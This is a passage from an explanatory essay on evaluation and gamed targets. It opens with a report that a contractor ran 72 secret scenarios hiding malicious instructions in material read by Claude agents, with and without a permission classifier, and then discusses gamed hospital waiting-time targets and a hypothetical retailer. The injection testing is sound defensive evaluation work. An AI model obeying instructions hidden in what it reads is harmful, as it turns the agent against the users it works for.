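Secrecy doesn't guarantee that a test is hard enough, either. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios, kept secret from Anthropic, in which malicious instructions were hidden in material the agent read. Each scenario was tried ten times, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But with the permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The result suggests that the models resist these attacks well, but it is very little evidence of how well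 the classifier works.

### Whether a gamed target can be better than none

A target can do some good even when people game it. In the early 2000s, England's health service gave hospitals star ratings that depended heavily on waiting times, and attached rewards and sanctions to them. Waiting times fell further in England than in Scotland and Wales, which did not use such direct incentives. Some English hospitals manipulated their figures, so part of the reported improvement was false, but patients probably did better than they would have without the targets.

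The same could happen at the invented retailer. Suppose a target leads its staff to cut true violations from 200 to 120 a month and also to relabel some of the confirmed ones, so that the reported count falls from 160 to 60. Reported violations would fall by about 63% when the real fall was 40%. Customers would still be better off than at a firm that measured nothing and still had 200 violations a month.

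The argument fails when gaming changes the work itself. If supervisors approved bad refunds to keep the rejection rate low, a target would leave customers worse off than no target. The retailer can tell whether this is happening only if it keeps at least one measure that nobody has a reason to distort, such as an independent audit sample that doesn't affect anyone's pay.
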